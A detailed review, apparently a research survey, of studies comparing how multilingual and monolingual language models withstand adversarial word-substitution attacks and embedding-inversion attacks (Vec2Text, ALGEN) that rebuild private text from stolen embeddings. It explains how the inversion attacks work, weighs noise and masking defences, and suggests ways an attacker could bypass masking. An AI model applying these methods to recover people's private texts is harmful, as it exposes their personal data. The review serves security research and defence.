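Comparing languages gives a less clear answer. On SIB200, TextFooler succeeded against XLM-R large 39% of the time in lower-resourced languages and 26% of the time in high-resourced ones. On Taxi1500, the rate was 58% in both groups and higher in medium-resourced languages. The largest Goldfish models, one per language, show a similar gap on SIB200, 50% to 34%. Sharing a model with other languages therefore isn't the only reason lower-resourced languages are easier to attack on SIB200.

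The lower-resourced group looks worse when the averages include languages that some models lack. XLM-R large's figure for that group on SIB200 rises from 39% to 53%, while the 1 GB Goldfish's rises only from 50% to 52%. The monolingual model now appears marginally safer, but its average omits some of the hardest cases because the 1 GB Goldfish exists only for languages with plenty of text. For each of the 267 languages with less than 1 GB, Chang and colleagues also trained a model on all the available text. Lent did not test those models, although they would have been the natural monolingual choice for many of these languages.

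### What else separates the models

mBERT, XLM-R and Glot500 are encoder-only models, which process each word using the words on both sides of it. Lent describes all the victim models this way, but the Goldfish models follow the design of GPT-2, a text generator that processes each word using only the words before it. A changed word may affect classifiers built on the two designs differently, so the gap between Goldfish and XLM-R could come partly from the design.

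The models also learned from very different amounts of text. Goldfish training stops at 1 GB per language, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge is far less than exists for high-resourced languages. XLM-R had no such cap. The models differ in size too, and Lent attributes much of the multilingual models' advantage to this.

Lent acknowledges that the study has no true like-for-like comparison. One practical constraint Lent gives is the lack of monolingual models based on BERT or XLM-R. No full set exists for the 70 languages, but some of them do have such a model, including English (BERT itself) and Arabic (AraBERT, which Lent cites). Outside the 70, *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) lists both a monolingual Tibetan BERT and a multilingual model that covers Tibetan. Running TextFooler on BERT and mBERT in English would have removed the difference in design with little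 extra work.

Some models may also have seen the test texts during training, which Lent did not check. Chang and colleagues excluded the collection behind SIB200 from Goldfish's training data. XLM-R predates most of that collection's translations, so it could have seen the English originals but is unlikely to have seen many of the translations. Bible verses are a bigger concern because they have been online in many languages for years. XLM-R base's advantage over the 1 GB Goldfish is larger on the Bible dataset, possibly because XLM-R had seen the verses in training, but Goldfish's training text may include the Bible too.

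### Models trained on a few related languages

Lent also tested three models trained on smaller groups of languages: IndicBERT v2 with 26, SlavicBERT with 4 and CINO, for minority languages of China, with 8. They withstood attacks better than monolingual models of similar size in some languages but not in others. They sometimes matched the larger multilingual models but rarely beat them. Lent concludes that adding languages does not guarantee better security.

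The comparison put these models at a disadvantage. For each language, Lent compared the one relevant model with the best of the four Goldfish models and the best of the four multilingual models, chosen by their results under attack. Even if all the models are equally robust, the lowest of four attack success rates will usually be lower than a typical one, because the rates vary partly by chance. A small, consistent benefit could therefore have gone unnoticed.

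CINO is also an awkward test case because it is built on XLM-R, as *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* notes, and so had already learned from about 100 languages before its developers specialised it. It did poorly in Kazakh because it had learned the language in Arabic script, while the test sentences are in Cyrillic.

An attack designed for one language can be effective against multilingual models. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) replaces Tibetan syllables with others that have similar embeddings, and reports high success against six classifiers. All six were versions of CINO, so the result doesn't show whether a Tibetan-only model would have been less vulnerable.

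## Recovering text from embeddings in four European languages

Lent was also a co-author of the 2024 paper on embedding inversion that did much to start the claim that multilingual models may be more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues attacked two encoders (models that turn text into embeddings), one English and one multilingual, and recovered far more English text exactly from the English encoder than from the multilingual one. They based the claim on other results, mainly how much data an attacker needs and a defence that protected only the English encoder.

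### How the attack rebuilds a text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced the attack, which they call Vec2Text. The attacker has a stolen embedding *e* and can send any text to *φ*, the encoder that produced it, but cannot look inside the encoder. The goal is to find the text *x̂* whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of *e*:

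*x̂* = arg max over *x* of cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*), where cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Morris and colleagues assume that different texts almost never share an embedding, so an attacker who finds a text with a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to the target embedding can be confident that it is the original. Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces allows roughly 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 pieces.

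The attacker therefore trains two models to do the searching. To get training data, the attacker runs ordinary text through the encoder *φ* and keeps each passage with its embedding. The original experiment used five million Wikipedia passages. A base model learns from these pairs to guess a text from its embedding alone. A second model, the corrector, learns to improve a guess. Its input is the stolen embedding *e*, the embedding of the current guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It learns the probabilities *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *e*, *x*ₜ, *φ*(*x*ₜ)), where *x*ₜ is the guess in round *t*. Both models start from T5-base, a text generator from Google.

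Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from Wikipedia about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first row is the base model's guess.

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Cosine with the stolen embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The third guess was wrong only in lacking a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

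Embedding each guess again accounts for most of the attack's success. After 50 rounds, a corrector trained with that feedback recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for one trained without it. The first guess matters much less. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 50.0% of texts when it started from random word pieces and 51.6% when it started from the base model's guess. The attacker can also work on several guesses at once, propose several corrections to each, and keep the results whose embeddings are closest to the target. This more than doubled exact recovery in the main experiment, to 92.0% of 32-piece passages.

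Longer texts are harder to recover. Morris and colleagues attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and exactly recovered 60.9% of passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of passages of up to 128 tokens. An imperfect reconstruction can still reveal someone's identity. From embeddings of clinical notes with invented patient names, the researchers recovered 89.2% of the full names but only 26.0% of the notes word for word.

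Partial recovery is usually measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two texts share. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, reports a BLEU of 49.4 for the Wikipedia passages after one round of correction, close to the original score of 50.7.

### English text from two encoders

Chen and colleagues ran this attack on GTR-base, an English encoder, and on multilingual-e5-base (ME5), which is based on XLM-R. They trained an attacker for each encoder on English passages from Natural Questions, the Wikipedia-based collection that Morris and colleagues had used, and tested it on 500 texts. The results first appeared in the preprint *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (January 2024) and did not change in the final version. In the last row, the attacker considers eight guesses at a time.

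| Stage of the attack | GTR, BLEU | ME5, BLEU | GTR, exact | ME5, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 27.2 | 28.8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 correction | 48.6 | 47.9 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 corrections | 83.3 | 74.5 | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| 50 corrections | 84.3 | 75.0 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| 50 corrections, eight guesses | 92.4 | 80.9 | 82.0% | 35.0% |

The base attack scored slightly higher on ME5 than on GTR, by 1.6 BLEU points. This difference is of little use to an attacker, because the base attack recovered almost no texts exactly and the quality of the first guess hardly affects the final result. At full strength, the attack recovered 82% of the texts from GTR and 35% from ME5. This same-language comparison counts against the claim that multilingual models are more vulnerable.

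Sampling error on the 47-point gap is only about 5 points either way. Chen and colleagues trained each attacker only once because training was expensive, so the variation between runs is unknown. Their 82% for GTR was ten points below what Morris and colleagues reported for much the same experiment, which suggests that the variation could be large, but probably not large enough to explain the whole gap.

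A more serious problem is that GTR and the attacker are both built on T5, which Chen and colleagues suggest could explain the difference. GTR's developers had also trained it on Natural Questions. When Chen and colleagues tested the attackers on unfamiliar English sentences from another collection, they still recovered text more accurately from GTR's embeddings, with a BLEU of 39.1 against 27.0 for ME5. Familiar test material is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the shared T5 structure could still be. A fairer test would add an attacker built on a model unrelated to T5, which the study lacks.

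Another possible reason is that ME5 seems to place even very different texts close together, which may give the corrector less information for improving its guesses. On the unfamiliar sentences, the two base attacks were equally poor, with BLEU scores of 5.8 for GTR and 5.9 for ME5. Yet the embeddings of their guesses had an average cosine of 0.73 with the targets for GTR and 0.93 for ME5. The experiment doesn't show whether this closeness comes from the number of languages or from some other part of ME5's training.

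### One training language or four

Most of the paper instead compares different attackers against a single victim model, ME5. Chen and colleagues used MTG, a collection of parallel texts in English, French, German and Spanish. They left out its Wikipedia portion because T5 and ME5 had been trained on Wikipedia. They trained one attacker on each language and a fifth on all four, using 1.25 million sentences from each.

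| Language of the text | Base attack, one language (BLEU) | Base attack, four (BLEU) | Full attack, one language (BLEU) | Full attack, four (BLEU) | Exact, one language | Exact, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.6 | 10.8 | 48.5 | 32.0 | 12.0% | 7.4% |
| French | 18.6 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| German | 13.3 | 13.7 | 69.5 | 54.1 | 47.4% | 29.6% |
| Spanish | 23.2 | 27.1 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 65.0% | 56.8% |

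Before any correction, the four-language attacker did better than the one-language attackers in every language except English. At full strength, it did worse in all four languages. It exactly recovered about 90% as many texts as they did in French and Spanish, and about 60% as many in English and German.

Chen and colleagues built their original argument on this result. According to the preprint's abstract, multilingual models are potentially more vulnerable because an attacker who does not know the language of a text can do comparably well with less data. Chen and colleagues put the reduction at three-quarters per language. In the abstract published at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in August 2024, they dropped this reason and instead pointed to defences developed for English. The data comparison remains in the body of the June 2024 version, which has the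 same title and abstract as the ACL paper.

A multilingual encoder gives an attacker a practical advantage. Suppose a company embeds messages in four languages with ME5. A thief who steals the embeddings can train one attack model and use it on all of them without sorting them by language. If the company used a separate encoder for each language, the thief would need four attack models.

However, Chen and colleagues did not attack a Spanish-only encoder, so the result does not show that ME5 leaks more of a Spanish message than such an encoder would. They also did not train a one-language attacker on just 1.25 million sentences, so it is impossible to tell whether the other three languages helped the attacker or whether 1.25 million Spanish sentences were nearly enough on their own. If they were enough, an attacker might need no more data to attack a monolingual encoder.

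The saving may also be smaller than it sounds. According to the paper, the one-language attackers trained on three to five million sentences each, so 1.25 million could be as much as two-fifths of the data for some languages, though Chen and colleagues' conference poster gives five million for every language. Training data is also cheap. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents of 70 word pieces each through OpenAI's service cost $35 at 2023 prices. Computing time is the larger expense, at up to eight days on four graphics processors per model, and the four-language attacker trained on about as many sentences in total as a one-language attacker.

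Chen and colleagues also point to the higher cosine scores after four-language training as a sign that the reconstructions are closer to the original texts. Those scores are hard to trust because the paper's examples contain inconsistencies that it doesn't explain. In one, an exactly reconstructed English headline has a cosine of 0.9653 with the original, although identical texts should score 1. In another, the score of a French guess alternated between 0.9712 and 0.9992 from round to round, although the guess stayed the same.

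### Why English was the hardest to recover

The one-language attackers recovered 65.0% of the Spanish texts exactly but only 12.0% of the English ones. Chen and colleagues did not expect this, since the English attacker had the most training data. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that ME5 protects English best.

Chen and colleagues tested one possible reason, that translated wording might be more predictable. MTG's French, German and Spanish texts had been machine-translated from English, with human checking. The researchers translated the English test sentences into Spanish and back, then ran the four-language attacker on the result. BLEU fell from 32.0 to 17.4, so they rejected the idea. This doesn't settle the matter, because the attacker was trained on translated French, German and Spanish but untranslated English, so the round trip produced a kind of English that was not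 in its training data.

Text length may explain more of the gap. Chen and colleagues cut every text off at 32 word pieces, and T5's vocabulary was designed mainly for English, so it tends to break Spanish words into more pieces. When they raised the limit to 64, the average test text was 38 pieces in English and 63 in Spanish. A 32-piece limit would keep most of a typical English text but only about half of a Spanish one, leaving less for an attacker to recover in Spanish. At the 64-piece limit, exact recovery was 32.8% in Spanish and 16.6% in English, a ratio of about two to one, down from more than five to one at 32 pieces.

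All four languages are widely used and have plenty of digital text. A side experiment on Finnish and Hungarian recovered almost no text exactly, but it used a different encoder, a different attacker and only a million training texts. For Finnish, the corrector mostly produced empty output, which looks more like failed training than evidence that Finnish embeddings are safe. The group's later study covers other scripts.

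### Attackers trained on the wrong language

Chen and colleagues also compared how well attackers trained on English could recover French, German and Spanish texts from GTR and ME5 embeddings. Against ME5, such an attacker tends to write its guess in English, so the words don't match the original even when the meaning does. Chen and colleagues therefore machine-translated each guess into the original language and scored it again. The table shows the final version's BLEU scores.

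| Language of the text | GTR, as written | GTR, translated | ME5, as written | ME5, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10.9 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| German | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Spanish | 10.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.9 |

If we take the better of each encoder's two scores, ME5 leaked slightly more text than GTR in all three languages. This is the only undefended comparison in the study that supports the full claim, and the support is weak. All the scores are far below the 69.5 to 80.0 that attackers trained on the right language achieved on ME5. GTR is also an odd choice for French customers, so a French encoder would be a better comparison.

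The result also depends on the version of the paper. In the preprint, the translated Spanish score for ME5 was 4.7, well below GTR's 10.1. Other results on unfamiliar text changed even more. When Chen and colleagues trained the ME5 attacker on English MTG sentences and tested it on Natural Questions, BLEU was 15.4 in the preprint and 42.9 in the final version. For the four-language attacker, BLEU was 10.8 in the preprint and 31.8 in the final version. The final paper does not say what changed, so these tests deserve less weight than those whose results stayed the same.

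Later work also found that knowing the language helps the attacker. *ALGEN* (2025), which presents an attack that needs far fewer examples, tested attackers in the same four languages and found that each did best on its own language. *LAGO* (2025) reports that attacks transfer better between similar languages. Both papers compare attackers and languages, so they don't show whether a monolingual encoder would be safer.

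### Noise protected GTR but not ME5

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from a test of a defence. Morris and colleagues had proposed adding a little random noise to every number in an embedding before storing it:

*φ*_noisy(*x*) = *φ*(*x*) + *λε*, with each entry of *ε* drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

The aim is to find a value of *λ* that degrades the reconstruction without doing much harm to search. In their test on GTR, *λ* = 0.01 reduced BLEU to 13% of its original value but lowered search quality by only 2%.

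Chen and colleagues repeated the test on both encoders, using English texts from 12 search tasks and ten rounds of correction. The search score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the first ten results rank the relevant documents. The table shows attackers trained on the same English data for both encoders. Its last row shows a second defence, masking, which Chen and colleagues devised.

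| Defence | GTR, search | GTR, BLEU | ME5, search | ME5, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 61.6 | 0.351 | 49.1 |
| Noise, *λ* = 0.001 | 0.334 | 50.3 | 0.351 | 41.4 |
| Noise, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.328 | 9.9 | 0.329 | 34.1 |
| Noise, *λ* = 0.1 | 0.003 | 1.8 | 0.001 | 3.9 |
| Masking | 0.333 | 4.7 | 0.351 | 10.5 |

Without a defence, the attack recovered more text from GTR embeddings than from ME5 embeddings. With noise at *λ* = 0.01, BLEU fell to 9.9 for GTR but only to 34.1 for ME5. At *λ* = 0.1, neither encoder was useful for search.

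For a company that relies on this defence, GTR was the safer of the two encoders, and adjusting the amount of noise to suit ME5 would probably not change that. At *λ* = 0.01, ME5's search score had already dropped by 6.5%, compared with 1.7% for GTR. To limit ME5's loss to 1.7%, the company would have to add less noise, and the attacker would then recover at least as much text as before.

A test on documents in all four languages gave similar results. At *λ* = 0.01, BLEU fell from 16.0 to 5.8 for GTR and from 14.3 to 12.9 for ME5. The starting scores are so low that the test adds little to the English result.

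Chen and colleagues conclude that defences designed for monolingual models do not protect multilingual ones. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one defence and one pair of encoders, which differ in structure as well as in languages. Calling the defence "English-based" is also misleading, because its formula does not depend on English and the noise failed to protect ME5 even when the texts and the attacker's training data were both English. The problem seems to lie in how ME5 represents text, which may or may not be related to its other languages. The noise may also protect GTR less well against an attacker who trains on noisy embeddings, a possibility that Morris and colleagues acknowledge but neither team tested.

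### Overwriting a single number

Masking replaces the first number in each embedding with a code for the text's language and leaves the rest unchanged. On the English search tasks, it barely affected search but reduced BLEU by 92% for GTR and by 79% for ME5. It reduced BLEU by 69% for the four-language attacker on ME5. Unlike noise, masking greatly weakened the attack on both encoders, although the attacker still recovered more from ME5 than from GTR.

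Search still works because each test covers documents in only one language. Every document gets the same code, so the change barely affects their ranking. In a collection that mixes languages, the codes would differ between documents and could distort the ranking. Chen and colleagues did not test mixed collections, which are what a company with customers in several countries is most likely to have.

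The protection is probably fragile. GTR's embeddings contain 768 numbers, and masking leaves 767 of them intact. An attacker who knows about the defence could overwrite the same number in the training embeddings and train on those, or replace the code with a typical value before the attack. Chen and colleagues report no test of either approach. Their results show that masking confuses an attacker who does not expect it, but a company would need much more evidence than that before trusting it with private messages.

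### Commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Kareem Elaasar and Cristina Videira Lopes trained a Vec2Text attacker for GTR and for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each attacker on 800 short English texts from each of five categories. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

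| Type of text | GTR | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

GTR, the English encoder, leaked the least in every category. This does not show that multilingual models are more vulnerable, because Elaasar and Lopes do not establish which languages the commercial encoders learned from and used no text in languages other than English. The encoders' embeddings also differ in length, with 768 numbers for GTR, 1,024 for Mistral's encoder and 1,536 for OpenAI's, and exact recovery rose with length. Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating length as the cause, since other differences between the encoders could produce the same ranking.

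The attackers may not have had equal training either. At the reported batch size, two passes through the training data would take about 27,000 steps. Elaasar and Lopes selected base attackers that had trained for 34,194 steps on GTR and 136,772 on OpenAI's encoder. Different batch sizes could account for this, but the paper does not mention any. There was only one training run per encoder.

Their attack was also much weaker than the full version. It made at most five corrections and kept one guess at a time, which helps to explain why it recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR, while Morris and colleagues had recovered 92.0%. GTR and ME5 had similar results after one correction but very different results after twenty, so a short attack can be a poor guide to how encoders would rank under a longer one.

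The study cannot show whether multilingual encoders are more vulnerable, but it is relevant to the caveat about T5. Elaasar and Lopes also built their attackers on T5, and GTR still had the lowest exact recovery of the three, so sharing a structure with the attacker evidently doesn't always make an encoder the easiest target. The shared structure could still have made GTR easier to attack, so the gap between 82% and 35% might not hold against a different attacker.

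## Recovering text from embeddings in twenty languages

The first inversion study covered four languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. *Against All Odds*, by Chen and colleagues, extended the attack to 20 languages and added two monolingual encoders, one for Hebrew and one for Chinese. ME5, the multilingual encoder, leaked more German, Hebrew and Chinese text than the monolingual encoders did, the opposite of the earlier result for English. But the monolingual encoder in the German comparison was built for English, so only the Hebrew and Chinese results compare ME5 with an encoder built for the language of the text.

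### How much text ME5 gave away

The 20 languages use 12 scripts and, according to the abstract, belong to eight families, although the paper's list has nine. Chen and colleagues trained attackers on 12 of the languages. They used the other eight, including Amharic and Korean, only to test attackers trained on other languages. They trained no attackers on Yiddish or Meadow Mari, to avoid harming the people who speak them.

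The training text came from CulturaX, a web collection in 167 languages. Hindi, Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu had 600,000 samples each, and the other eight training languages had one million each. Every language had 500 test samples. The attack was again Vec2Text, but the attack models were built on mT5, a version of T5 that covers about 100 languages.

The table shows how well an attacker trained on each language recovered text from ME5. Word F1 counts matching single words. As before, the full attack makes 50 corrections with eight guesses at a time. The study does not report how many texts the attackers recovered exactly.

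| Language (script) | Words per text | First guess, BLEU | Full attack, BLEU | Full attack, word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 13.4 | 30.7 | 44.5 | 65.7 |
| Mongolian (Cyrillic) | 12.0 | 28.2 | 43.6 | 64.7 |
| German (Latin) | 17.3 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 61.9 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 15.0 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 54.7 |
| Turkish (Latin) | 14.7 | 18.2 | 24.5 | 50.4 |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 13.5 | 17.3 | 22.9 | 48.2 |
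| Gujarati (Gujarati) | 11.1 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 48.2 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 15.2 | 19.1 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
| Hebrew (Hebrew) | 13.9 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 45.1 |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 29.2 |
| Japanese (Japanese) | 2.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Punjabi (Gurmukhi) | 11.1 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the published abstract, Chen and colleagues call languages in the Arabic and Cyrillic scripts "particularly vulnerable", along with Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi and Gujarati. The results for Cyrillic fit that description. Kazakh and Mongolian, which are both written in Cyrillic but come from different families, have the two highest scores under the full attack.

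The case for Arabic script is weaker, because German scored higher than both Arabic and Urdu. It depends mostly on Urdu, whose BLEU score rose to 50.1 when the attacker also trained on Arabic. Arabic reached only 28.7 in that experiment, while German reached 37.7 when the attacker also trained on Turkish. Among the Indo-Aryan languages, Punjabi had the best first guess of all 12 languages and reached 52.9 with a second training language. Hindi and Gujarati never scored above 31, possibly because their training sets were smaller.

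The low scores for Chinese and Japanese are hard to interpret. A Japanese text of 32 word pieces normally contains far more than three words, so the software that counted the words probably failed to separate them. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and a text counted as three words has no four-word runs.

### ME5 against three monolingual encoders

Chen and colleagues compared ME5 with GTR on German, with AlephBERT on Hebrew and with text2vec on Chinese. They trained one attacker per encoder for each language. Each cell below gives the monolingual encoder's score first and ME5's second. ROUGE is another measure of word overlap.

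| Text and stage | BLEU | Word F1 | Cosine | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (GTR / ME5), first guess | 15.07 / 25.88 | 39.86 / 55.46 | 0.7985 / 0.9460 | 38.19 / 57.22 |
| German, 1 correction | 14.52 / 27.35 | 39.83 / 56.69 | 0.9083 / 0.9563 | 38.55 / 58.78 |
| German, full attack | 15.54 / 31.35 | 42.17 / 61.85 | 0.9718 / 0.9982 | 41.15 / 64.62 |
| Hebrew (AlephBERT / ME5), first guess | 8.99 / 14.84 | 34.17 / 38.89 | 0.8601 / 0.9646 | 2.79 / 91.63 |
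| Hebrew, 1 correction | 9.95 / 16.32 | 36.27 / 41.81 | 0.8773 / 0.9588 | 2.46 / 92.30 |
| Hebrew, full attack | 10.56 / 18.77 | 37.98 / 45.10 | 0.9018 / 0.9477 | 2.98 / 93.04 |
| Chinese (text2vec / ME5), first guess | 6.53 / 16.73 | 21.87 / 27.84 | 0.8723 / 0.9484 | 6.82 / 81.82 |
| Chinese, 1 correction | 6.19 / 17.12 | 22.05 / 28.33 | 0.8548 / 0.9701 | 7.04 / 82.29 |
| Chinese, full attack | 6.01 / 17.50 | 21.75 / 29.20 | 0.8576 / 0.9543 | 7.51 / 83.35 |

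ME5 leaked more in all three languages, at every stage and on every measure. Under the full attack, its BLEU score was 2.0 times GTR's in German, 1.8 times AlephBERT's in Hebrew and 2.9 times text2vec's in Chinese.

The German result is weak evidence about monolingual encoders because GTR was trained on English. GTR is built on T5, whose training data included some German, but an encoder that represents German poorly will keep less of a German text for an attacker to recover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GTR leaked more than ME5 in English, where its best BLEU score was 14.33% higher. A German encoder would have been a better comparison for ME5, but they did not test one.

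The Hebrew and Chinese results compare models on text in the same language, and they support the claim that multilingual models are more vulnerable. How strongly they support it depends on BLEU and word F1, because the other two measures, ROUGE and cosine similarity, are unreliable here. In Hebrew, the full attack had a word F1 of 38 against AlephBERT and 45 against ME5, but ROUGE scores of 3 and 93. Both measure word overlap, so their results should not differ that much. Cosine similarity is unreliable because ME5 seems to give even very different texts similar embeddings.

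The attack was also weak. Corrections more than tripled the English BLEU score against GTR in the earlier study, but they slightly lowered the Chinese score against text2vec. The Chinese ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the first guess. In English, corrections reversed ME5's early lead, but that lead was only 1.6 BLEU points. The gaps were 5.9 points in Hebrew and 10.2 in Chinese, so a stronger attack might narrow them without reversing them.

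The embeddings that Chen and colleagues attacked also differ from those a thief would normally get. They averaged the outputs of an encoder's first and last layers to make the text easier to recover, since the first layers hold more information about the exact wording. Companies normally store an encoder's standard output, which for ME5 comes from the last layer. The attacker in the study's scenario could not compute the average without seeing inside the encoder. The averaging may also have exposed some encoders more than others, but the paper does not repeat the comparison on standard embeddings.

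The encoders differ in purpose as well as in languages. The study's version of text2vec is for recognising paraphrases, a task that favours discarding exact wording, which is what BLEU measures. Chen and colleagues do not report how well any of the encoders searches Hebrew or Chinese text, so text2vec and AlephBERT may have leaked less because they kept less useful information. The two results support the claim, but testing a second Hebrew or Chinese encoder could easily change that conclusion.

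### When the attacker writes in the wrong language

An attacker trained on German tends to write German when given the embedding of an Arabic text. Chen and colleagues call this language confusion, a term from research on chatbots that answer in the wrong language. It can affect a whole line or single words. In one of their examples, the output was a mostly coherent German sentence with an English term in it.

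An example from *ALGEN* shows how far this can lower a word-matching score. The original French text is "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone" (an organic compound that contains only carbon), and the attacker's guess is "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two share no words, so the score is 0. Machine translation turns the guess into "un composé chimique composé de carbone". Three of its six words now appear in the same order in the nine-word original, so *P* = 1/2, *R* = 1/3 and F1 = 0.4, although the attacker has learned nothing new. An attacker who cannot read French may prefer the English guess. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a text stayed private, unless someone has also checked the meaning.

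Chen and colleagues found that confusion also happens with a monolingual encoder, although the first inversion study had attributed it to the multilingual one. When they gave attackers trained on German the embeddings of Chinese texts, the output mixed German, English and other languages if the embeddings came from the monolingual GTR, and was more consistently German if they came from the multilingual ME5. Confusion should matter much less in the comparison of encoders above, where each attacker had trained on the language of the text.

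Chen and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the language of the output, using 1,789 results from ME5 and 170 from monolingual encoders. Information about script, language family, writing direction and word order improved the predictions. An attacker could use such patterns to choose training languages, but they did not test an attack that relied on the predictions.

*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* replaces the simple question of whether the language was right with a score called language confusion entropy:

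*H* = −Σ over expected languages of (1 − *p*) log *p* − Σ over unexpected languages of *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of the output in each language. If German is the only expected language, *H* is 0 when the output is entirely German and about 0.24, using natural logarithms, when it is 90% German and 10% English. For inversion, the expected languages include both the language of the text and the attacker's training language. German output for an Arabic text therefore counts as expected if it comes from an attacker trained on German, even though it shares no words with the original.

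The researchers applied the score to the inversion results from ME5 and measured its rank correlation with BLEU, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the results were grouped by the language of the text, more confusion went with lower BLEU (−0.62), partly because words in the wrong language rarely match the original. The correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant when the attacker had trained on the language of the text. It was positive (0.66) when the results were grouped by the attacker's training language, so confusion does not reliably show how well an attack worked. The study did not include a monolingual victim, so it cannot show whether multilingual encoders are more vulnerable.

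### What a second training language added

Chen and colleagues also trained attackers against ME5 on pairs of languages to see whether a shared script or language family helps. A shared script helped Urdu most, doubling its BLEU score from 25.0 to 50.1 when the attacker also trained on Arabic. The table gives the full attack's BLEU scores for the four Indo-Aryan languages when each was paired with a related language, or with Kazakh or Turkish, which are unrelated to them and use different scripts.

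| Language of the text | Alone | With a related language | With Kazakh | With Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 0.0 | 52.9 (Gujarati), 50.8 (Hindi), 30.9 (Urdu) | 46.7 | 25.4 |
| Urdu | 25.0 | 33.0 (Gujarati), 32.8 (Hindi), 31.4 (Punjabi) | 0.0 | 31.8 |
| Hindi | 22.3 | 28.9 (Punjabi), 28.7 (Gujarati), 27.9 (Urdu) | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| Gujarati | 22.4 | 30.3 (Urdu), 29.5 (Hindi), 24.2 (Punjabi) | 29.8 | 28.2 |

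Punjabi's zero almost certainly comes from a failed training run. The first guesses were good, but the corrector then produced output averaging 21 words for 11-word texts. The attacker trained on Kazakh and Urdu failed in the same way, with normal first guesses followed by output averaging 21 words. Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained on pairs such as Kazakh and Urdu are more robust against inversion, but the model trained on that pair was the attacker, and the encoder under attack had not changed.

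In their control results, Kazakh, an unrelated language, raised Punjabi to 46.7, well above the 30.9 it reached with its relative Urdu. This contradicts their claim that Punjabi gave meaningful sentences only with a related language. Turkish, also unrelated, helped Urdu, Hindi and Gujarati about as much as most of their relatives did. For these languages, any second language often seems to have been enough.

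The control experiment was meant to rule out the extra training data as the cause. Chen and colleagues point out that Kazakh scores fell from 44.5 to between 34 and 39 in three of the control pairs, despite the added data. But they had cut every language in those pairs to 600,000 samples, so Kazakh had lost 40% of its own data. Turkish lost as much data, but its score stayed within about a point of the original. The amount of data may also have contributed to Urdu's doubled score, because the attacker had 1.6 million samples in that run and 1.2 million when Urdu was paired with a related language. Shared script may well help, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the amount of text.

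### Attacks that need few examples

The attackers in these experiments needed at least 600,000 examples each. *ALGEN* describes an attack that works with 1,000 stolen embeddings or fewer, provided the attacker also has the matching texts. The attacker first trains a text generator on embeddings from an encoder of the attacker's own, using 150,000 public texts. The leaked pairs serve only to work out how to convert the victim's embeddings into the attacker's format. If *E*_V and *E*_A hold the embeddings of the leaked texts from the victim's encoder and the attacker's, one text per row, the conversion is a matrix *W*:

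*W* = (*E*_Vᵀ*E*_V)⁻¹*E*_Vᵀ*E*_A

This choice makes *E*_V*W* as close as possible to *E*_A in squared distance. The attacker multiplies any other stolen embedding by *W* and passes the result to the generator, with no correction steps afterward.

The researchers measured recovery with Rouge-L, an F1 score based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. With a single leaked text, the attack scored about 10, which they describe as partly successful. Random embeddings scored 7.1, so one leaked text helps an attacker very little.

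The attacked encoders included GTR, which allows a limited comparison with multilingual encoders. The table shows Rouge-L scores for attacks that used 1,000 leaked texts and a generator trained on the language of the text.

| Victim model | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 19.2 | 24.0 | 8.5 | 20.9 |
| mBERT | 21.3 | 22.8 | 9.2 | 21.7 |
| mT5 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
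| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 24.2 | 22.7 | 9.6 | 21.3 |
| T5 | 29.3 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 31.8 |

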